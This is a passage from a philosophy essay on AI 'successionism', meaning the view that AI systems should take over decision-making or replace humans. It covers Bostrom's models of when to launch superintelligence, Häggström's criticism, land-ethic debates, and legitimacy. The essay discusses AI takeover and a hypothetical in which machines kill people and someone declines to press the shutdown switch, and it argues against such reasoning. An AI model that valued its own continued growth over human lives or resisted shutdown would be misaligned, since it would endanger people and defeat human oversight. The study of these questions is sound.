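The hominid also had almost nothing to lose. Roughly a hundred thousand generations separate her from us, and in each of them mothers raised children very like themselves. No generation had to give its land or food to strangers so that we could exist. An AI takeover, by contrast, could happen within the lifetime of today's schoolchildren.

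The Neanderthals, whom Sutton mentions in passing, are a closer comparison. They vanished about 40,000 years ago, not long after modern humans spread across Europe, and researchers still argue about how far our ancestors were responsible. If a Neanderthal had foreseen this and found a way to keep modern humans out, Shakespeare would never have been born, but few of us would say she acted wrongly.

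We should also be suspicious of how easily we condemn the hominid. We are the descendants she would have prevented, so we are glad she didn't. If evolution had produced a cruel and stupid species instead of us, its members would probably be glad too. A hen on an intensive farm, if she could understand the question, might think the hominid should have said no.

And the hominid couldn't have known about Shakespeare. Most kinds of hominid have no descendants alive today. If she had stopped evolution because she thought the future was too risky, she would have been like someone who doesn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won. A great deal would have been lost, but her decision might still have been reasonable.

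We are in a better position than she was, because we don't have to accept or refuse all successors at once. Sutton compares AI systems to children, and asks whether you would want a button that could turn your child off for doing the wrong thing. Patel draws a different conclusion from the same comparison, saying that parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president but should try to raise him to be honest in case he does. Patel adds that if we somehow knew the next generation of humans would be Nazis, we wouldn't hand over power to them just because they were human. By the same reasoning, calling AI systems our offspring doesn't settle whether we should hand over power to them.

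### Who decides and who feels

The word "successionism" covers two claims. Control successionism is the view that AI systems, not people, should make the important decisions. Experiential successionism is the view that the world could be as good, or better, if the only beings with experiences were artificial.

The claim about control and the claim about experience need separate arguments. Someone might think machines would govern better than politicians, and want them to do so for people's benefit. Someone else might think an artificial mind's happiness is worth as much as ours, and still want human voters to remain in charge. Shiller defends the claim about experience. Sutton's four steps are about control, but his remark about consciousness going on without "meat humans" is about experience.

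Control is the more immediate issue for AI companies. By late 2026, people in the industry were arguing about "handoverism", or planning to let AI systems take charge. According to *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Axios reported that executives were pushing back against a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. *Being Against Handoverism* argues that the companies have no better plan, and that every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a small group with "successionist-lite" views, who don't mind, or would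 even prefer, a future in which AI systems run things.

Control successionism comes in milder and stronger forms. In a mild form, software that can't take bribes decides planning applications, but elected officials can overrule it. In the strongest form, people shouldn't judge what is good even in their own lives. But someone could hold any of these views just because they believe AI would make better decisions, without valuing the rise of AI for its own sake.

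Daniel Faggella's position is harder to classify. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on the "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence that deserves "to steer the future beyond humanity". At a symposium he held on the subject in New York, a former congressman said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed.

Faggella differs from those who rely on a trend because he requires a successor to be "worthy". An unworthy successor might defeat us, so he needs a standard that doesn't depend on who wins. His standard is "potentia", the Latin for power, which he uses roughly to mean the whole range of abilities that living things can develop. If every ability counts, a machine that is superb at making paperclips has a great deal of potentia, and the standard leads to the same absurd results as maximising complexity. Limiting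 potentia to worthwhile abilities would require us to know which those are before we could apply the standard.

Another objection is that if a theory of value is wrong about love, we have less reason to trust what it implies about the next billion years. In an essay on AI companions, Faggella recommends that men treat virtual girlfriends as muses who spur them to work harder. This may be practical advice, but most people don't love their spouses because it makes them more productive.

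Faggella's defenders reply that his critics have misunderstood the question. They say he is asking which process should shape the future, and doesn't assume that AI systems will take our place. The answer might be some kind of democracy, many centres of power, or a long period of reflection before anyone does anything irreversible. His guests do differ a good deal. One imagines the worthy successor as a whole civilisation that AI tools help to become wiser. In *Brian Thomas Swimme*, Faggella introduces a cosmologist whose work begins from the claim that humanity is "not the center of value".

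This is a better question than who will win, and one can answer it without expecting humanity to disappear. But "process" here means a way of making decisions. People value democracy for what it does for voters, which is to treat them as equals and give them a chance to get rid of bad governments. If a network of unfeeling machines held elections for a million years and counted every vote correctly, it is hard to see whom the elections would be fair to.

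## How does each view change decisions about speed and risk?

People can agree about when to start an intelligence explosion even if they disagree about whether it has final value. If one person counts only people alive now and another counts everyone who might ever live, they can disagree completely about timing even though both think the explosion has no final value.

### Counting only people alive now

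In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how soon superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well existing people live. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will eventually kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play stays safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die, as about 170,000 do every day.

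His simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let p be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Let L₀ be the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and L₁ the life expectancy if the launch goes well. Launching gives people (1 − p)L₁ more years on average, since they get nothing if it fails. That is more than L₀ whenever

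p < 1 − L₀/L₁

For L₀, Bostrom subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result to 40 years. For L₁, he supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy person in her early twenties in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. So launching raises life expectancy if

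p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97% limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom also accounts for improvements in quality of life by multiplying L₀ and L₁ by quality weights. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise from 33% to 67% in the 60-year case, but only from 97% to 99% in the 1,400-year case.

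The limit also varies from person to person. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to every life. A child with 70 years left gains from a launch only if the risk is below 22%, while a woman of 80 with nine years left gains if it is below 69%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people, and that giving extra weight to the worst off probably favours speed.

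### When waiting is better

We could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so that it is p₀e<sup>−rt</sup> after t years. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/L₀ before the launch and m₁ = 1/L₁ after a successful one. If the launch happens at time t, the average number of years people have left is

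E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>)/m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup>(1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m₁

The first term is the time people live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or at once, if this is negative. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

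| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The top row is alarming, but it follows from the first model. If waiting never makes the launch safer, a 95% risk is still below the 97% limit.

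In the second row, someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait until it has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would raise the chance of success from about 81% to 83%. But in the model about 2.5% of people would die during that year, so waiting no longer helps.

That death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by assuming that everyone faces the same risk of death every year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, less than 1% of those alive. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so with a delay of a few years, far fewer of them would miss their chance of a long life than in his model. The best delays are probably longer than those in the table.

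The figures also depend on whether we discount the future, as many economists do, by counting next year's benefits as slightly less valuable than this year's. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years counts as about 18 years now, and one of 1,400 years counts as only about 33. The limit for launching now instead of never then drops from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%. Bostrom points out that discounting can even favour an earlier launch, because someone who expects life to become wonderful will want that to happen soon.

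Bostrom also considers risk aversion. He observes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. He therefore uses a health economics formula in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so value rises more slowly than length. This lengthens many of the delays, though not by much when safety work is fast. But the formula still allows a lot of risk. Leaving discounting aside, it implies that a man with 40 years left should accept an even chance of dying today in return for an even chance of living a little over 100 more years, which most people would probably also refuse.

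A more realistic model divides the wait into two phases, before and after the technology is ready to use. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the technology is ready, because researchers can then study the actual system and get its help. Progress slows once they have solved the easier problems. In many versions of this model, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years at that point, and sometimes to hurry beforehand to reach it sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, they should decide when to launch as the results come in, launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing.

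Medicine could also change the answer. Suppose we became confident that doctors would be able to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait than would die during a ten-year wait now. So even someone who cares only about existing people might do better to fund research on ageing than to hurry AI.

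Bostrom has warned that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable based on the first model, which shows only that launching raises life expectancy under certain assumptions. His own table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes that misreading more likely. He also says in the paper that no particular policy follows from its analysis alone. Nobody controls the timing, and attempts to delay AI could backfire. A pause might come too early to be useful, move the work to less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban.

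### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position Bostrom's paper argues for "abhorrent". He acknowledges that Bostrom still takes the danger of extinction seriously and hasn't joined those who want AI to replace us. But he objects that Bostrom, who did much to make people care about the far future, has now written a paper that gives it no weight.

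Häggström calls the paper's statement that it considers only existing people a "deniability clause". The paper can support the case for speed, and if readers object, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. But philosophers often work out the implications of views they don't hold, and Bostrom mentions existing people in his subtitle. The charge is fairer against the paper's slogans. When Bostrom writes that the right comparison is with surgery, he doesn't add "if future generations don't matter", so a minister who remembers only the comparison won't know that it depends on that condition.

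The comparison depends on that condition. A patient who dies on the operating table leaves behind her children, her city and everyone who will be born there. In Bostrom's models, it makes no difference whether anyone is left behind. He notes that p, the probability that a launch kills everyone, could also stand for the share of humanity it is expected to kill, so a 19% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 19% of people. But in the second case, the surviving 81% could rebuild and have children.

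*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a similar difference in a model of how patient people are. For purely selfish people, the chance of dying alone and the chance of dying along with everyone else are equally good reasons to be impatient. For people who care about their descendants, extinction is a stronger reason because it would kill their descendants too. People who come to believe that extinction is likely may therefore care less about the future and have less incentive to spend money on preventing it.

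Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom ignores much of what existing people want. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives. A grandmother may want to delay the launch for her grandson's sake, but the grandson may want to hurry it for hers, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that he also cares about people who aren't born yet, and that nothing in the model cancels that out. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. (He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.)

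Even modest concern for future generations would change the result a lot. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching after 9.4 years gives existing people an average of about 910 more years, with a 19% risk of extinction. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait about 20 years instead, which would lower the risk to about 6%. They would still expect to live about 820 years. So the paper's advice suits people who give almost no weight to what happens after them, and there are probably fewer of them than the model requires.

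### Counting everyone who might live

Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), shows how much the answer changes when future people count fully. It estimates how many lives we lose by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If advanced computers could use each star's energy to perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10<sup>17</sup>, the supercluster could support 10<sup>38</sup> minds at a time. We would then lose about 10<sup>38</sup> lives for each century of delay, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second.

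He gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that minds can be simulated. If each star supported ten billion biological people, a one-second delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing risk matters more than speed, even though this argument seems to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions might hasten or delay the settlement of space by years or decades. If a billion years of good lives are at stake, reducing the risk of losing them by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or ten million years. He therefore said that a utilitarian who wants to maximize total welfare should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of permanent failure by a single percentage point.

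The two papers are consistent, because Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people should emphasize speed more, so that those people live long enough to benefit. A defender of the total view doesn't mind whether the people who settle other galaxies are alive today, so she can accept a delay.

However, she needn't support every pause. Bostrom defines existential risk as the risk that intelligent life originating on Earth will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. A permanent ban on advanced technology could keep people on Earth until the Sun made it uninhabitable, which for her would be nearly as bad as extinction now. If a 50-year pause lowered the risk from AI by five percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent ban by six, she should oppose it because of the ban, since the 50-year delay itself would hardly matter to her.

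Bostrom's definition also refers to intelligent life from Earth, which could include machines. If AI systems killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy minds, most of the potential lives he was counting would still exist. A defender of the total view would mourn the eight billion deaths but couldn't call the outcome a near-total loss. Someone who believes in process value can reach a similar judgement even if the machines feel nothing.

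### Adding process value

An example with invented numbers shows what process value adds. Suppose never launching superintelligence would be worth 1 to present and future people, and a successful launch would be worth 10. Assume the machines have no feelings, so their survival adds no welfare. But a believer in process value thinks their continued growth in intelligence is worth w, whether or not any people are left. The table shows the chances of each outcome if we launch now and if we wait for safety work first.

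| Outcome | Value | Launch now | Wait, then launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People thrive and AI growth continues | 10 + w | 5% | 48% |
| People die and AI growth continues | w | 50% | 42% |
| People die and AI growth ends | 0 | 45% | 10% |

If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and only people count, we shouldn't launch. Launching now is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while never launching is worth 1.

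If growth counts as well, we have to add w in the first two rows, which have a combined probability of 55%. Launching now is then worth

0.5 + 0.55w

This is more than 1 when w is above 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. To favour this launch, someone would therefore have to value the growth of unfeeling machines more than about 91% as much as the whole future of humanity without superintelligence. A person who used process value only to break ties would give it far less weight than that. But someone who did value the machines' growth that highly would have to support a launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

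Now add the option of waiting. It is worth 0.48 × 10 = 4.8 to people, and growth continues in 90% of cases, so its total value is

4.8 + 0.9w

Waiting is better than launching now at every positive value of w. If w is 2, launching now is worth 1.6 and waiting is worth 6.6. If w is 100, launching now is worth 55.5 and waiting is worth 94.8. The more she values the growth of AI, the more she loses by launching now, because a hasty launch is more likely to end that growth.

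She needn't worry much about the delay itself, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2003. If the machines' growth might last a billion years, waiting ten years loses one part in a hundred million of that time. If she also values the speed of the explosion, a later start wouldn't make it any slower once it began, but a pause halfway through might bother her more.

(Someone who thinks that an explosion has negative final value can use the same sums. With these numbers, she should still prefer waiting to never launching unless w is below about −4.2.)

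### When waiting might last for ever

The example assumes that the launch does eventually happen. Bostrom worries that it might not, because a pause could harden into a ban, particularly if every country agreed to enforce it. Suppose there is an even chance of this. Waiting is then worth half of 4.8 + 0.9w plus half of 1, which comes to

2.9 + 0.45w

If we wait, growth continues in only 45% of cases, compared with 55% if we launch now. The believer would therefore favour launching now only if w is more than 24, which means valuing the machines' growth at more than 24 times everything humanity could have without superintelligence.

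If the chance of a permanent ban is below about 39%, no value of w is large enough to favour launching now, because waiting gives both people and the process a better chance. Process value favours haste only if waiting would probably lose the process, whether through a ban, a nuclear war or something else that stops AI for good. Supporters of a fast launch who appeal to the value of the process need evidence that this is likely, not just that the process is valuable or that delay is frustrating.

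The kind of pause matters too. Bostrom thinks a permanent stop is unlikely if the leading company uses up its lead by working on safety, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. People who believe in process value have little reason to oppose that kind of pause. They and defenders of the total view have more reason to worry about a worldwide ban with no end date.

### If the machines outlive us

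Process value can still affect decisions that don't involve speed. In the example, an outcome in which everyone dies but AI survives is worth 0 to someone who cares only about people, and w to someone who values the process. If w is positive, the person who values the process considers this outcome less bad than the other person does.

This changes which risks she most wants to reduce. Suppose a government can afford one of two research programmes. The first would prevent some of the cases in which machines kill everyone and keep growing. The second would prevent equally many cases in which people and machines are destroyed together. Each programme would turn 10% of launches into complete successes. If only people count, each is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the government has no reason to prefer either. If growth also counts, the first is still worth 1, since the machines would have kept growing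 anyway, but the second is worth 1 + 0.1w. She should choose the second, even if it costs a little more or saves slightly fewer people.

Her view can also lead her to accept greater danger to people. Suppose a change to the machines' design would cut the chance that people thrive from 48% to 47% but raise the chance that growth continues from 90% to 95%. If she values continued growth w times as much as people thriving, the expected loss for people is 0.01 and the expected gain for the process is 0.05w. She should make the change if w is more than 0.2, but someone who cared only about people would reject it.

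In an emergency, even a small w could matter. Suppose the machines have begun to kill people and an engineer can reach a switch that would shut them all down for good. Humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving if she presses it and no chance otherwise. On the earlier scale, pressing the switch is worth 0.1 and leaving it alone is worth w. If she valued the machines' growth at only 0.2, far too little to make her favour launching now, she would still have to leave the switch alone, unless she thought people had a claim on her that this calculation omits.

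## May people be made to bear costs for the sake of a process?

The engineer who leaves the switch alone adds people's lives and the machines' growth into a single total. Many people would say she owes it to humanity to press the switch, whatever the total is. So even if an intelligence explosion has final value, we still need to know what anyone may do to people for its sake. Environmental philosophers debated a similar question in the 1980s about deer, owls and forests.

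### Regan's charge

Few conservationists object when Leopold's land ethic requires shooting some deer to save a hillside. But Leopold counted humans as plain members of the community of living things too, and they do far more damage than deer. In 1984 William Aiken concluded that Leopold's principle would make it our duty to eliminate 90% of our species. Regan's phrase "environmental fascism" expresses the same worry, and *Inherit the Wasteland* reports that Marti Kheel compared the land ethic's defenders to totalitarians. NYU Press' *Ecofascism* notes that no ecofascist regime has existed so far, so the complaint is about what the theory would permit.

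Regan's own theory starts from individuals. According to the lecture notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights*, he holds that every "experiencing subject of a life" has inherent value, and that nobody may use such a being merely as a means to someone else's ends. Killing a man to save a forest would use him in this way, no matter how valuable the forest is.

Callicott held the kind of view that Regan attacked. In *Animal Liberation* (1980), he wrote that the moral worth of individuals, including humans, depends on their relation to the whole. He suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many people as bears. He also compared Leopold's ethic with Plato's *Republic*, in which the state kills babies conceived without its permission.

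If we replace Leopold's community with an intelligence explosion, a researcher's life is worth whatever she contributes to it. Once the machines design their successors better than she can, she contributes nothing, and the land that grows her food could hold solar panels instead. Unlike a forest, which has room for some people, an explosion may soon have no use for any. Regan's theory would protect her. If the machines were conscious, it would protect them too, so engineers couldn't delete each generation just to make room for the next.

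### Callicott's reply

Callicott later changed his position. *Ethical Theories and the Environment* dates the change to works of 1989 and 1999, after *The Case for Animal Rights* appeared in 1983. In *The land ethic*, Callicott argues that Leopold meant to add to our existing duties, not to replace them. A woman who becomes a citizen of a republic still has to look after her parents. In the same way, belonging to a community of living things doesn't cancel our duty to respect human rights.

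These duties can conflict, so Callicott proposes two rules for ranking them. One gives priority to duties that come from older and more intimate communities, which puts family before country and people before forests. The other gives priority to duties that protect stronger interests, and it can reverse the first rule's ranking. For example, a father should normally put his own children first, but he shouldn't buy them luxuries while his neighbours' children go hungry.

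So Callicott does not promise that people will always come first. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man in occupied France who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Under the rule about intimate communities, he should stay. But Callicott thinks he should go, because France's destruction would be a greater loss than his mother's despair. He also thinks Americans should protect the spotted owl and its ancient forests even if loggers lose their jobs, because a government can compensate the loggers and they can find other work. But if saving the trees meant killing thousands of loggers, he would put the loggers first.

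The rule about intimate communities offers little support for an intelligence explosion, which is new, impersonal and perhaps not a community at all. Its supporters can make a better case under the rule about stronger interests. Suppose that an explosion must start now or never, and that a million translators will lose their jobs if it starts. A supporter could say that the explosion's whole existence is at stake, while the translators would lose only their present work.

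But France and the owl already existed and could be destroyed, whereas an explosion that hasn't started can't be. Hardly anyone thinks a young man must leave his mother to help found a country that nobody has yet thought of. France is also a poor example of a whole with value of its own, because its destruction would have been terrible for the French. Callicott himself would be unlikely to support making people bear costs for such an explosion, since he rewrote Leopold's principle to say that we should disturb the community of living things only on normal scales of space and time.

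Callicott's rules are also too vague to apply to the kind of risk that AI companies might impose. People's interest in avoiding a small chance of death might count as strong, because a life is at stake, or as weak, because death is so unlikely.

### Three ways of giving a process weight

Suppose a laboratory can start an intelligence explosion now or in ten years, after more safety work. Starting now would expose each of the world's eight billion people to an extra one-in-a-million risk of death, roughly the risk of driving a few hundred miles. That comes to 8,000 expected deaths. The machines feel nothing and no one else will ever benefit from them, so the only reason to start now is the value of the process itself.

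**Free weighing.** Someone might weigh the value of a process against welfare, as they would any other good. On this view, the laboratory may start now if ten extra years of the explosion are worth more than 8,000 lives. Suppose the whole explosion is worth as much as the lives of everyone now alive, its value is spread evenly over time, and it will end on the same date whenever it starts. If it would last a billion years, ten more years are worth 80 lives, so the laboratory should wait, but if it would last 10,000 years, they are worth eight million lives, so the laboratory should start.

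Under free weighing, the laboratory in the 10,000-year case may impose a risk of nearly one in a thousand. It may also kill seven million people whose names it knows, if that is the only way to start early. On this view, the only morally relevant difference between exposing people to a risk and killing them is the number who can be expected to die. Regan's charge is fair against free weighing.

The objection also applies to many welfarists, who might sacrifice individuals too. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, raises it against maximising the satisfaction of preferences, asking why the Romans shouldn't feed a few Christians to the lions if enough spectators want to watch. But the spectators would enjoy the killing, whereas the sealed machines benefit no one.

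**Weighing within rights.** Someone else might give weight to process value but refuse to violate anyone's rights for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) mentions two well-known descriptions of rights: Ronald Dworkin's "trumps" over claims about the general good, and Robert Nozick's "side-constraints" on what we may do to pursue it. On either description, it would be wrong for the laboratory to kill seven million people, however long the explosion would last.

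It is less clear whether the laboratory may impose a one-in-a-million risk of death. If every risk of death violated a right, nobody could fly a plane over a house. One answer is that people may impose small risks on one another through activities that benefit everyone exposed. A woman who lives under a flight path can take a plane herself, and she gets medicines and letters that came by air. She gets nothing from the sealed machines, so on this view the laboratory may not expose her to the risk.

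Another answer is that people have a right only against risks above some level, say one in 100,000. Then the laboratory may go ahead. But a hundred laboratories could go ahead on the same grounds, and together they would expose everyone to a risk of about one in 10,000. So any such limit has to apply to the total risk.

The most cautious believer in process value would use it only to break ties between options that are equally good for individuals. She would tell the laboratory to wait, since starting now is slightly worse for everyone.

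She has to be careful about what counts as equally good. Suppose the machines' discoveries did get out, and an early start would save 8,000 people with a rare disease. The expected deaths would balance, but healthy people would bear a risk for the sake of sick ones. If that counts as a tie, process value could determine who is put in danger. She would be safer requiring that nobody's prospects get worse. That requirement would be met if the discoveries lowered each person's own risk of death by one in a million.

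Exact ties like that almost never happen. If she also treated near ties as ties, ignoring any difference of up to, say, eight expected deaths, a thousand such decisions could lead to 8,000 more deaths, as many as the laboratory's early start. She would then be weighing lives against the process.

The table shows what each view implies about starting early, including when the project is safe but taxpayers have to fund it.

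| View | One-in-a-million risk, no benefit to anyone | Same risk, offset for each person | No risk, but taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free weighing | Yes, if the extra years are worth over 8,000 lives | Yes | Yes, if it is worth more than other uses of the money |
| Weighing within rights | No, unless people have rights only against larger risks | Yes, unless each person must consent | Yes, if it is worth more than other uses of the money |
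| Tie-breaking | No | Yes | No, unless the money would do nobody any good elsewhere |

Someone who thinks process value is important but agrees with Regan about persons should choose weighing within rights. Tie-breaking is safer, but under it process value would almost never affect a decision.

### Taxes, bears and consent

Governments already spend public money on things that many taxpayers don't care about, such as opera houses, ruined abbeys and remote wildernesses. They do this mostly for people's benefit, but not always. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country has joined, begins by recognising the "intrinsic value" of biological diversity. So a government that spent some money on a process for its own sake would have precedents. Taxpayers who thought this was a waste would each lose a few pounds, and they could vote for a party that promised to stop it.

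He couldn't get his life back by voting. People sometimes risk their lives for heritage, as firefighters did in 2019 when they went into the towers of Notre-Dame in Paris during the fire. But the firefighters had chosen a dangerous job, and nobody sent in passers-by.

A harder case is Trentino, in northern Italy, where the authorities reintroduced brown bears around 2000. In 2023 a descendant of those bears killed a man who was out running. If part of the reason for having bears there is that they are valuable for their own sake, then the government has imposed a small risk of death on people for a contested good. Anyone who thinks this was permissible can't say that imposing such risks is always wrong.

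Trentino's bear policy is still a poor precedent for the laboratory. Voters there choose the provincial government, people who fear bears can stay out of the woods, and the authorities can capture a dangerous bear or abandon the policy. The laboratory affects everyone on Earth, and they cannot avoid it by going elsewhere.

The laboratory might offer to pay for people's consent. American regulators value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so by their standards a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth a little over $10. Paying everyone that much would cost over $80 billion. Many people would probably take the money, but some would refuse, babies couldn't consent, and the laboratory has no way to protect those who say no. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. That is too strict for air travel, where nearly everybody gains something from the general practice,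 but it seems less excessive when most of the people at risk don't see the only gain as a gain.

### Who may decide?

Gabriel writes about which principles to build into AI systems, but his argument applies to the laboratory too. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people can accept as fair even though they disagree about morality, rather than to discover the true moral theory. Even if someone discovered that theory, she probably couldn't convince everyone else of it by evidence and reasoning alone. If she then built a powerful technology around it, she would be imposing her values on them, and Gabriel warns that this could become a form of domination. The laboratory's directors would do something similar if they risked other people's lives because they were sure that explosions matter.

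Gabriel discusses three ways to find fair principles, one of which is to look for existing agreement. He thinks human rights are the best candidate, since African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found reasons to support them. Most people agree that individuals deserve some protection from violence, but there is no comparable agreement that intelligence explosions are good for their own sake. Gabriel admits that human rights mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious how they apply to AI. But he cites Henry Shue's view that human rights protect people against the standard threats of their time, and reckless laboratories could become such a threat.

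Another way is to ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows her position in society or her moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and would want to rule out actions that benefit nobody. Starting the sealed machines early is such an action. A believer in process value could object that this rule assumes her view is false. But people behind the veil know they have lives to lead and don't know whether they care about explosions, so they have an obvious reason to protect their lives.

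The remaining way is to vote. Gabriel says voting can make a principle legitimate by showing that people have actually endorsed it, which is more than showing that it is justified. A national vote could authorise spending taxes on the sealed machines, but it couldn't authorise a risk to billions of foreigners. A worldwide vote would be better, but a minority could still reasonably ask why they should be put in danger because the majority wants explosions.

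Tasioulas doubts that arguments from disagreement can avoid taking sides. The claim that we should respect people who disagree with us is itself a moral claim, and somebody may reject it. Someone committed enough to the explosion could say that it matters more than respecting other people's opinions. She would be consistent, but she couldn't complain if other people disregarded her opinions in turn, for example by demolishing her laboratory to build a cathedral that they thought mattered more.

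She might also say that a ban would impose human-centred values on her. To some extent it would. But a ban on the sealed machines puts nobody's life at risk, so it imposes much less on her than she wants to impose on others. (If the machines would also cure diseases, a ban could cost lives, and the argument would no longer be about process value alone.)

### Whose interests do these arguments serve?

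Some critics think that grand theories about the future of intelligence mainly help the companies that build AI. In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They think this ambition produces systems that harm marginalised people and concentrate power, while talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps the builders escape accountability. Tasioulas likewise argued in 2022, when AGI was easier to treat as remote, that big technology companies had shaped AI ethics to protect their commercial ambitions, and that AGI often distracted people from the systems already in use.

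In *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) worry that debates about the rights of future machines draw attention away from people whom biased software already harms, such as defendants whom a risk-assessment program wrongly labels dangerous. They tried to measure this distraction by counting publications, research grants and policy documents on both topics.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Reducing bias |
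|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Separate grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |

Academics write about as much on robots as possible moral patients as they do on bias. But per publication, research on bias gets about three times as many grants and over seven times as many policy documents. Karthikeyan and Boudourides see a mismatch between what academics discuss and what governments act on. The same figures could mean that funders and governments already give priority to present harms, and they are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that research on such harms is "comparatively underfunded". Karthikeyan and Boudourides accept that their data don't show one subject displacing the other. Their comparison also doesn't cover work on process value.

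Even if process value were very convenient for AI companies, that wouldn't make it false. An umbrella seller may be right that it is going to rain, but his motive gives us a reason to check the forecast ourselves. Likewise, if the laboratory's directors stand to make a fortune by starting early, nobody should rely on their word that the risk is only one in a million.

Believers in process value can also make the same accusation against human-centred ethics, that it suits the human beings who wrote it. In a 1980 paper, Callicott reports the argument that philosophers who said only rational or language-using beings matter morally still didn't want anyone to experiment on babies, who can't reason or talk. This argument supports both the accusation and the charge of speciesism. Human-centred principles can suit companies too. Gabriel notes that private industry produced the largest share of the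 84 AI ethics codes in one survey.

So each side can accuse the other of self-interest, and neither accusation shows who is right about value. But when a woman objects to the laboratory's plan because it might kill her, the danger to her life is her argument, not a selfish motive hidden behind a moral one. The directors' profits, by contrast, have no bearing on whether the explosion would be good for its own sake.

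## How can one act while unsure which view is right?

A minister has to decide whether a laboratory may run the sealed machines for the next hundred years. The machines feel nothing, and nobody will ever benefit from their work. Starting now would cause 8,000 expected deaths, spread thinly over the world. Ten years of safety tests would cut that to 80, but would lose a tenth of the explosion, because the project must end on the same date either way. She could also refuse permission permanently. She is 90% confident that only the welfare of individuals matters. Her remaining 10% of confidence, or credence, is in the view that the explosion also has process value, worth as much as eight billion lives.

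She could follow the view she finds most plausible and refuse. Newberry and Ord (2021) object in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that this rule's answer depends on how she counts views. If she divided her 90% equally among ten slightly different theories of welfare, each would get 9%. Process value, at 10%, would then be the view she finds most plausible, although she is 90% sure that it's false.

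### Multiplying stakes by credence

A demolition crew who think there is a 10% chance that a building is full of people shouldn't blow it up, even though it is probably empty. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend a method that treats moral uncertainty in much the same way. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours it. The minister scores each option on each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

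EC(option) = Σ pᵢ × CWᵢ(option)

Here pᵢ is her credence in theory i and CWᵢ is the score on that theory. The table measures everything in lives and omits rights.

| Option | Only individuals count (90%) | The process counts too (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
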